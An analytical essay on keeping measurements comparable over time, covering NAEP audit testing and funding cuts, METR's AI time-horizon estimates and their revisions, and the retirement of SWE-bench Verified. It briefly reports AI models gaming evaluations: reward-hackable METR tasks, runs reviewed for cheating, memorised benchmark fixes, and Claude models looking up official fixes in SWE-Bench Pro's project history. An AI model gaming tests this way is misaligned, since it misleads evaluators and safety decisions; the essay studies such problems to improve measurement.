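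High stakes can raise scores because teachers work harder at teaching the subject, but also because they concentrate on the kinds of question that tend to appear on the test. Better knowledge of the subject should also raise scores on a different test of it, while practice for one test mostly won't. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky educators attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

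Kentucky's schools may have taught things that the state test covered and NAEP didn't. That might explain part of the gap in mathematics, where NAEP showed at least some progress. It is harder to believe that children could become so much better at reading in two years without doing any better on another reading test.

Another objection is that students don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. Kiplinger and Linn, in *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, investigated this by putting a block of NAEP questions in another test in 1992 and comparing the results with those from NAEP's own 1990 test. The comparison came out differently for the first nine questions than for the last eight, and they could not tell whether this reflected the difficulty of the questions, the new setting or a real change in achievement. But low effort alone would not explain Kentucky's results. If students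 try equally little each year, NAEP will underestimate their ability but still show whether it is rising. To explain the results, their effort would have had to fall by just enough to cancel a huge improvement in reading.

RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* later compared Texas's state test with NAEP and again found much larger gains on the state test. The researchers had become suspicious when they gave their own tests in a small sample of Texas schools and noticed an unusual relationship between the results and the state's scores.

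An *audit test* of this kind works because schools have little reason to prepare for it. The National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999) warns that the closer NAEP comes to local tests, the less it looks like an independent, low-stakes measure. If Kentucky had begun paying teachers for NAEP results, it would have lost its best way to check whether its own scores were inflated.

### Which questions NAEP keeps secret

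After each assessment, NAEP publishes and replaces a few blocks of questions and keeps the rest secret for reuse. The published questions show parents and teachers what the test is like, but NAEP can't reuse them as anchors, so each release leaves fewer questions that link new results to past ones. Replacing too many blocks at once could also change the context of those that remain, which is another reason NAEP releases only a few.

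For two decades, the trend test had no new questions to replace its old ones. The 2004 redesign let NAEP field-test new questions. It used some of them in 2008 and 2012, and could then publish some of the old question blocks. NAEP wrote the new questions to match the 1979–82 objectives, because questions about today's curriculum would have changed what the test measures.

Keeping questions secret is difficult even when nobody means to cheat. The National Academies list development, printing, delivery, return and disposal as stages at which questions can leak. Students remember questions and discuss them, and teachers who supervise a test may later use similar ones in class. Some states publish their whole test every year, which makes a leak harmless but forces them to write new questions each time.

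NAEP's protection against cheating depends on low stakes as much as on secrecy. Most students never take the test, and those who do see only a small part of it, so a leaked block of questions would help few people. Even they would gain almost nothing, because no teacher receives a class result.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The federal government pays for NAEP and divides control of it between two bodies. NCES, part of the Education Department, writes the questions, chooses the samples, runs the tests and reports the results. The National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress created in 1988, decides the content and the schedule. The board is bipartisan and includes state politicians, teachers, school officials and business representatives. The education secretary appoints its members, but NCES's *NAEP 2026 Part A* describes the board as independent of the department.

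In March 2025 the Trump administration made sweeping cuts to the department's research arm. The administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, wanted to halve spending on NAEP, according to Youth Today. People familiar with the board's discussions told KQED they feared contractors might have to accept cuts that would damage the test and make it impossible to compare later results with those of 2024. The board chose to have fewer assessments and protect their quality rather than keep them all at lower quality.

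On 21 April 2025 the board dropped about a dozen assessments planned for the following seven years, including fourth-grade science, twelfth-grade US history, and writing at all three grades. *Fewer Subjects, Students, Data Points* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that the board also cut some state and city samples. Marty West, the board's vice chair, said in WBHM's *A new Nation’s Report Card shows drops in science, math and reading* that the changes were "not too unusual" in the history of the programme.

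The board protected the main reading and mathematics tests, which are also the most expensive part of NAEP. Cancelling fourth-grade science saves the work of writing its questions, but staff still have to visit schools to give the other tests. Youth Today reported that the savings would certainly be less than the 50% DOGE was demanding.

States have their own reason to keep NAEP, since it is the only regular test that lets them compare their students with students in the rest of the country. In April 2026 representatives of more than forty states joined a call about the schedule, and many showed interest in state-level results in eighth-grade civics and science. The following month the National Assessment Governing Board brought back state-level tests of twelfth-grade reading and mathematics for 2032, according to K-12 Dive. The board also announced plans to publish more results for individual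 states (National Assessment Governing Board, 2026).

A 2002 law requires the government to continue the long-term trend test in reading and mathematics at ages 9, 13 and 17, but doesn't specify how often. The board was therefore able to postpone the next round until 2033, at least eight years after the last. The Education Department had already cancelled the test for 17-year-olds, who last took it in 2012, according to The Hill's *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags*.

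## METR's time horizons for AI agents

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models in units of time, which readers can understand without learning a special scale like NAEP's. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

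By November 2026 METR had removed or changed 40% of its original tasks, added 73 others, moved its tests to new software, corrected a mistake in its statistics and introduced a second set of longer tasks. These revisions changed some models' time horizons by a third or more. The estimated growth rate has been steadier, though it also shifted when the tasks changed.

### From human times to a horizon

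METR tests models as *agents*, meaning a scaffold lets each model use tools and work in steps. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks, 29% of which have estimated times.

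Each model attempts each task several times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon in the original paper.

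This is a form of the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of h as the AI model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. NAEP estimates a question's difficulty from students' answers, while METR bases a task's difficulty on the human time, before any AI model has tried the task. The steepness also varies by AI model here, rather than by question as in NAEP.

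METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the results, lists several common misunderstandings of the term "time horizon". The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so two hours is what a new employee might need, not someone who knows the project well.

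### Why human time might outlast the tasks

Percentage scores saturate, and a score on a harder replacement test is in different units. The time a task takes a human has no upper limit, so METR can add longer tasks as models improve and still report results in hours, much as the staff at Mauna Loa could replace an analyser and still report carbon dioxide in parts per million.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared the time-horizon chart with the Keeling Curve, hoping that it could do for AI risk what Keeling's record did for the climate. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian cite the comparison but point out that a horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Two tasks that each take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor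 predictor of whether models would succeed. It is a much better predictor for software tasks, but the horizon still depends on which tasks METR includes.

### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its time horizon estimates. It had added 73 tasks and removed 15, taking the total from 170 to 228. It left 102 of the old tasks unchanged and changed another 53 by rewriting them, revising their human completion times, or both. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and some were easy to "reward-hack", which means a model could pass without doing the intended work.

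The revision increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the other 26.

METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and other models were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend much. METR used the old software to run the new tasks on two models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4, shortly before they became unavailable.

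These are the horizons in minutes for six of the models:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The early models' horizons fell and the later models' rose, so growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, the horizon would grow 6.9-fold in one year instead of 4.6-fold, and 48-fold in two years instead of 21-fold.

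Part of the change may come from the models, because the two trends used overlapping but not identical sets. METR's main explanation is that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The new doubling time falls within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR acknowledges that this is weak reassurance. The interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions shared many tasks and should have agreed more closely.

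### Joining the old results to the new

For the trend since 2019, METR kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with the new results for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the three oldest results are identical in both calculations and points at the end of a line strongly influence its slope. METR also did not adjust for the change of tasks. If the new tasks would have lowered the three oldest models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, the stitched trend understates growth. The effect on those models may have been smaller, though, because none of the 73 added tasks was among the 66 very short tasks that matter most for the weakest models.

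METR tested the change of software more carefully. It had moved from Vivaria, its own program for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed and many other testers use. To separate this change from the change of tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The horizons, again in minutes, were:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
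| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter with the new software and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer, but the geometric mean of the five changes was a fall of only about 6%. METR also compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on Vivaria, the old software, perhaps because its scaffold suited them.

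METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both programs and found almost no difference. GPT-4o had horizons of 6 and 5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56 and 57, and o3 116 and 119. This is good evidence that most of the January change came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. METR also used Vivaria for both estimates of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and that model's horizon still fell by a third, which supports the same conclusion.

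The scaffold can differ between models, as well as the software. METR says its staff try each new model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold that suits it. Human reviewers also check runs in which the model may have cheated and change the score if necessary. Tailoring the scaffold gives each model a fair chance to show what it can do, but a comparison between two models then depends partly on how well METR chose the scaffold for each.

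### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It had included a penalty on steep slopes, a common statistical technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the set, so its horizon lies near the long-task end of the curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long. For weak models the penalty tended to make the horizon too short, so the mistake exaggerated the growth in horizons from weak models to strong ones.

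The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR could apply it to old models without running them again, because it had kept the results of their attempts. NOAA was able to recalculate its carbon dioxide record for the same reason.

To check for other mistakes, Alexander Barry tested the remaining assumptions in a research note for METR, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at just under 12 hours.

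A model's measured horizon can fall when its results improve. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the whole fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

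METR (2026) had already described a related weakness in January. Because the curve can't fit short and long tasks separately, a model that gets better at very long tasks may get a shorter 80% horizon. METR had kept the simple curve partly to keep the method easy to understand.

Leaked tasks are another possible source of error. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but 34 of the 228 are public. Removing those usually changes a 50% horizon by no more than 10%. For Opus 4.6, however, it cut the horizon by 40%, or nearly five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model had done much better than its predecessor on a handful of public tasks about improving the performance of AI systems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type, so Barry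 thinks the scores are probably genuine.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are especially likely to be shorter than recorded, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. Allowing for this noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though Barry considers the method very uncertain.

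Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published 12-hour figure, when the estimate uses only private tasks and allows for noise. That is still just inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions about analysis.

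### A second set of longer tasks

The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans had not prevented saturation, but it gave METR a way to continue the measurements once it had longer tasks.

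Longer tasks are expensive, mainly because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two people attempt each would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a second set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so it doubled roughly every four months over the next 20 months, which is close to the fitted rate.

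The second set includes tasks that METR expects to take people much longer than those in the first. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of its human times are estimates. To join the two sets, an hour in one must be comparable with an hour in the other, which requires the human times to be equally accurate. If the estimates for the long tasks were 50% too high, a model whose true horizon is 18 hours would appear to reach 27, and the error would look like about two months of progress.

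Running the same models on both task sets can show whether the sets agree on shorter tasks, but not whether the new set is accurate at 27 hours, because the old set is unreliable above 16 hours. The only direct check is to time more people on long tasks, which is the expensive step that using estimates avoids.

### Tasks that need judgment

Programs can check whether code works but can't reliably check whether somebody has chosen a promising research question, so METR added some open-ended tasks on which people judge the results. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

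Models have improved on these tasks. A year earlier, their evaluation designs had been "clearly below the bar", whereas those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Nobody can calculate a doubling time from these grades, because nobody knows how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

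In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees had given them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. The investor and author Ramez Naam used this report and one from Google to estimate horizons for real work. Faisal writes that Naam's estimates at an 80% success rate were about 9 minutes for Google's model and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results would be 41 and 33 times longer.

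Naam's comparison uses extrapolated horizons for those models instead of ones METR measured, so the exact ratios are doubtful. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. If the gap between METR's tasks and real work stayed constant, METR's trend would still match growth in real work. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, METR's doubling time will describe progress on well-defined software tasks but not on the work of an AI company.

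### What changes under a different method

Many errors in the analysis affect the doubling time less than the horizon. If every human time is twice the true figure, every horizon also doubles, but each model's horizon is still the same multiple of its predecessor's, so the doubling time doesn't change. For the same reason, a constant undercount doesn't change the plankton recorder's trends.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how much errors in the human times could matter. The analysis allowed for how few people had attempted some tasks, for failed attempts, and for times that were guessed because nobody had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

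METR leaves out failed human attempts when it averages the times people took, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction for noise lowers them, so METR's horizons could be too high or too low overall.

ErnestScribbler identifies one error that could affect the doubling time but lacks the data to test it. If METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, they would have finished faster than an average professional, making the recorded times for those tasks too short. Because the newest models' horizons depend most on hard tasks, they would be too low relative to those of older models, and METR would be underestimating growth.

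Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves were better than METR's type of curve at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

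Both versions of GPT-4 in the January table are in this range. Where tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are almost equally hard, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. This sensitivity may help explain why the revision cut the two models' horizons by 35% and 57%. It also makes the trend since 2023 less certain, because these models are at the start of it.

Nguyen and Fithian did not recalculate the doubling time or dispute the exponential growth, and another of their results supports the trend. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, then rescaled the estimates to fit METR's chart. The two sets of points were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of models' relative ability even where the times in minutes are wrong. However, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will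 keep rising at the same rate on tasks longer than those in the first set, so a doubling from 30 hours to 60 might represent a larger or smaller improvement than earlier doublings.

Both reanalyses used METR's existing tasks, so they could not show what happens when the tasks change. In January, changing the tasks had shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations. The starting date matters even more. In the January version, the doubling time was 196 days for the stitched trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110 days. All of these figures show rapid exponential growth, but a difference between two of them is evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down only if they cover the same tasks and period.

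Forecasts are less certain than the record of past growth. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the January version of the data. The curves matched the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

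## SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test abandoned after 18 months

METR could revise its time horizons because it controlled the tasks, the software and the stored results. No organization had the same control over SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of whether AI models can repair software. OpenAI created it with academic researchers in August 2024, and developers reported their scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended another company's test, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

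### Real repairs, checked by the projects' own tests

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the scoring program then runs two kinds of tests from the project: tests that failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, which show whether the repair works, and tests that passed both before and after, which show whether it broke anything else. The model can't see the tests, and its repair has to pass all of them.

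The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so some tests reject other correct fixes. One task required an exact warning message that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

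OpenAI also ran GPT-4o on both versions, and the model's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new one. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain came at least partly from removing impossible tasks and not only from keeping easier ones.

OpenAI wanted a better test for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks from its models. In 2024 the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "medium" risk level for autonomy, and SWE-bench was one of several tests of that ability. A test that rejects correct repairs makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI warned at the time that large models had probably been trained on the tasks, which came from public web pages.

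### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark were to blame, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

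In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the original fix dealt with three reported problems, but the model received a description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the whole test is faulty. A model that fixed everything correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would then score about 84%.

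OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another AI model checked the strongest results to make sure it hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix when given a task's number and part of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix from the task number alone.

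This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. It also doesn't show that anyone trained on the test deliberately. The fixes were on GitHub before the test existed, so a developer that trained on public code would have picked up many of the answers without seeking them out.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, far above the 84% the audit implied, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered the hidden requirements or guessed them well, or the auditors may have been too strict. Anthropic had an AI model estimate how likely it was that each repair came from memory. Removing the suspicious tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, according to a summary of the analysis titled *SWE-bench*.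 The full lead was about 13 points, so copying from memory is unlikely to explain most of it. But the method mainly checks for text that matches the original fix, and could miss a model that remembers only the name of a required function.

### Whether the old scores can be joined to the new ones

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 use private code bought from start-ups, and 858 stay secret so that Scale AI can later check for overfitting to the public ones (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

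Deng and colleagues compare the new test with the old in a single sentence, reporting that leading models scored 23% on the new test and over 70% on the old. OpenAI reported scores on both tests for a time, but published no conversion between them. Other people's results allow a rough overlap run, in which the same models are scored on both tests. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* list scores for models that used the same scaffold, SWE-agent, on both tests. R&D World (2026) compiled Anthropic's own results for newer models.

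| Model | Source | Verified | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wizwand | 76.0% | 50.5% | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wizwand | 78.2% | 51.6% | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | R&D World | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | R&D World | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | R&D World | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |

The ranking is the same on both tests, but the difference shrinks from about 26 points to 15, so subtracting a fixed number would not convert one score into the other. Some shrinkage is expected near the top of a scale. If Pro were harder by a fixed amount, as in item response theory, a model's odds of success on Verified would be roughly a constant multiple of its odds on Pro. But the multiple is 3.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.2 for Claude Mythos 5. Faulty tasks in Pro may be limiting the strongest models' scores, or those models may have memorized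 more of Verified.

Even scores on Pro are hard to compare with one another. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 in their main results but 25.9% with tighter limits on the length and cost of each run. OpenAI later wrote that scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matched a run under the tighter limits, and the higher one matched Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5. Starting from 41.8% would reduce the rise from 57 points to 38.5.

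The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, has run models as old as GPT-4o on the new test, SWE-Bench Pro. This gives Pro a longer history but doesn't connect its scores to those from Verified. CAIS validated its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4, as described in its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The old test also remains in use outside OpenAI. R&D World lists no Verified score for GPT-5.5, but Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 2026 results from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic, most of them reported by the developers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still covered the test in July. The closest thing the test has to a maintained baseline is a separate leaderboard at SWE-bench, where the original academic authors run models in a common setup that has numbered versions and isn't tuned for higher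 scores.

### The replacement lasted five months

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the intended feature. One set of tests contained an error from the original project, so a correct repair would fail. A commenter later audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

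In May the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's test environments included each project's full history, so a model could look up the official fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Claude models had done this. Datacurve makes a competing test, DeepSWE, but others confirmed the problem. In June the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. GPT-5.5 hadn't changed, but its index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8's 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

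OpenAI published its own audit in July. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty and retracted OpenAI's recommendation. Some of the faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs, so the estimate doesn't cap an honest model's score at 70%.

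Some developers kept using the test but altered it. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a new model, gives a score from test environments that the model's developers had modified to stop models from finding the answers in the project history. This change makes the score more trustworthy but less comparable with earlier ones.

By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced DeepSWE with a test called FrontierCode, then moved to a new version of FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index in seven months. When the scoring rules changed for one component, Terminal-Bench, the firm regraded the models' saved work, much as METR recalculated its horizons from stored results. The firm couldn't do that when it replaced the tasks themselves.

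### Leaking and becoming too easy

Short lives are common among AI tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. They define a benchmark as saturated when its results can't reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score the test allows. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

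Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when S is 0.7 or above.

The share of 29 in 60 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop large tests from dominating, they treat a test of 500 questions as if it had only about 22, the square root of 500. On the mathematics test Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the usual standard error for 500 questions, the index would be 0.14. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

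The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. In February 2026 the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were between 80.0% and 80.9%, which gives an index above 0.99. Two months later Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Akhtar and colleagues use the term *stagnation* for such a plateau, where the top models are level but have not reached the limit of the test.

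Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, while keeping test data private made no clear difference. The finding about experts is tentative because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The number of questions is a predictor partly because it is used to calculate the saturation index. Expert screening does not guarantee that a benchmark will last. Three developers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but it was still abandoned after 18 months. In July OpenAI called for tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI models.

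The result on private data is compatible with OpenAI's evidence that publication had spoiled SWE-bench Verified, because a test can fail either by leaking or by becoming too easy, and secrecy prevents only leaks. Models may improve until they answer every secret question correctly. A leaked test can fail at any score, because a correct answer may come from memory instead of ability. Akhtar and colleagues measured how closely the top scores cluster, which can't reveal a leak. If one developer's model has memorised more answers than another's, a leak can even spread the scores out, so that the test appears to still measure differences in ability.

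The study is also weak evidence about secrecy, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy cut the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and in those cases the private group would look no better than the public one.

Fixing a leaked test takes unseen tasks of the same difficulty, while harder tasks are the remedy for a test that has become too easy. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were both unseen and harder. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6 points lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified, nobody could tell how much of the drop came from the added difficulty and how much from the model no longer having memorized answers to rely on. Running the model on unseen tasks as difficult as the old ones would have separated the two effects.

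### The developer as keeper of the standard

OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified, had its own models scored on it, and led the move away from it. There is a good case that OpenAI acted responsibly. It had warned about contamination from the start, and it published evidence against its own model. GPT-5.2's score of 80.0% was within a point of the best, so OpenAI had no embarrassing result to hide. It recommended a test on which GPT-5.5 later scored well below Anthropic's best models, and it retracted the recommendation when its own audit found problems with that test. The two audits required more than 2,200 reviews by engineers. Continuing to rely on a misleading score would have been worse than abandoning the test, especially for safety decisions.

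But a custodian would have audited the new test and linked its scores to the old one's before dropping the old test. OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but audited its tasks only afterwards, although an outsider found serious faults within a day. OpenAI had also reported scores on both tests for months, but it stopped reporting the old score without using that overlap to link them. Six weeks later Anthropic reported 93.9% on the old test, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for GPT-5.5. A developer that had fallen behind would also have had reason to stop reporting, and outsiders can't easily tell a principled decision from a convenient one. Anthropic, too, had an interest in continuing to report the test, because its models led on it.

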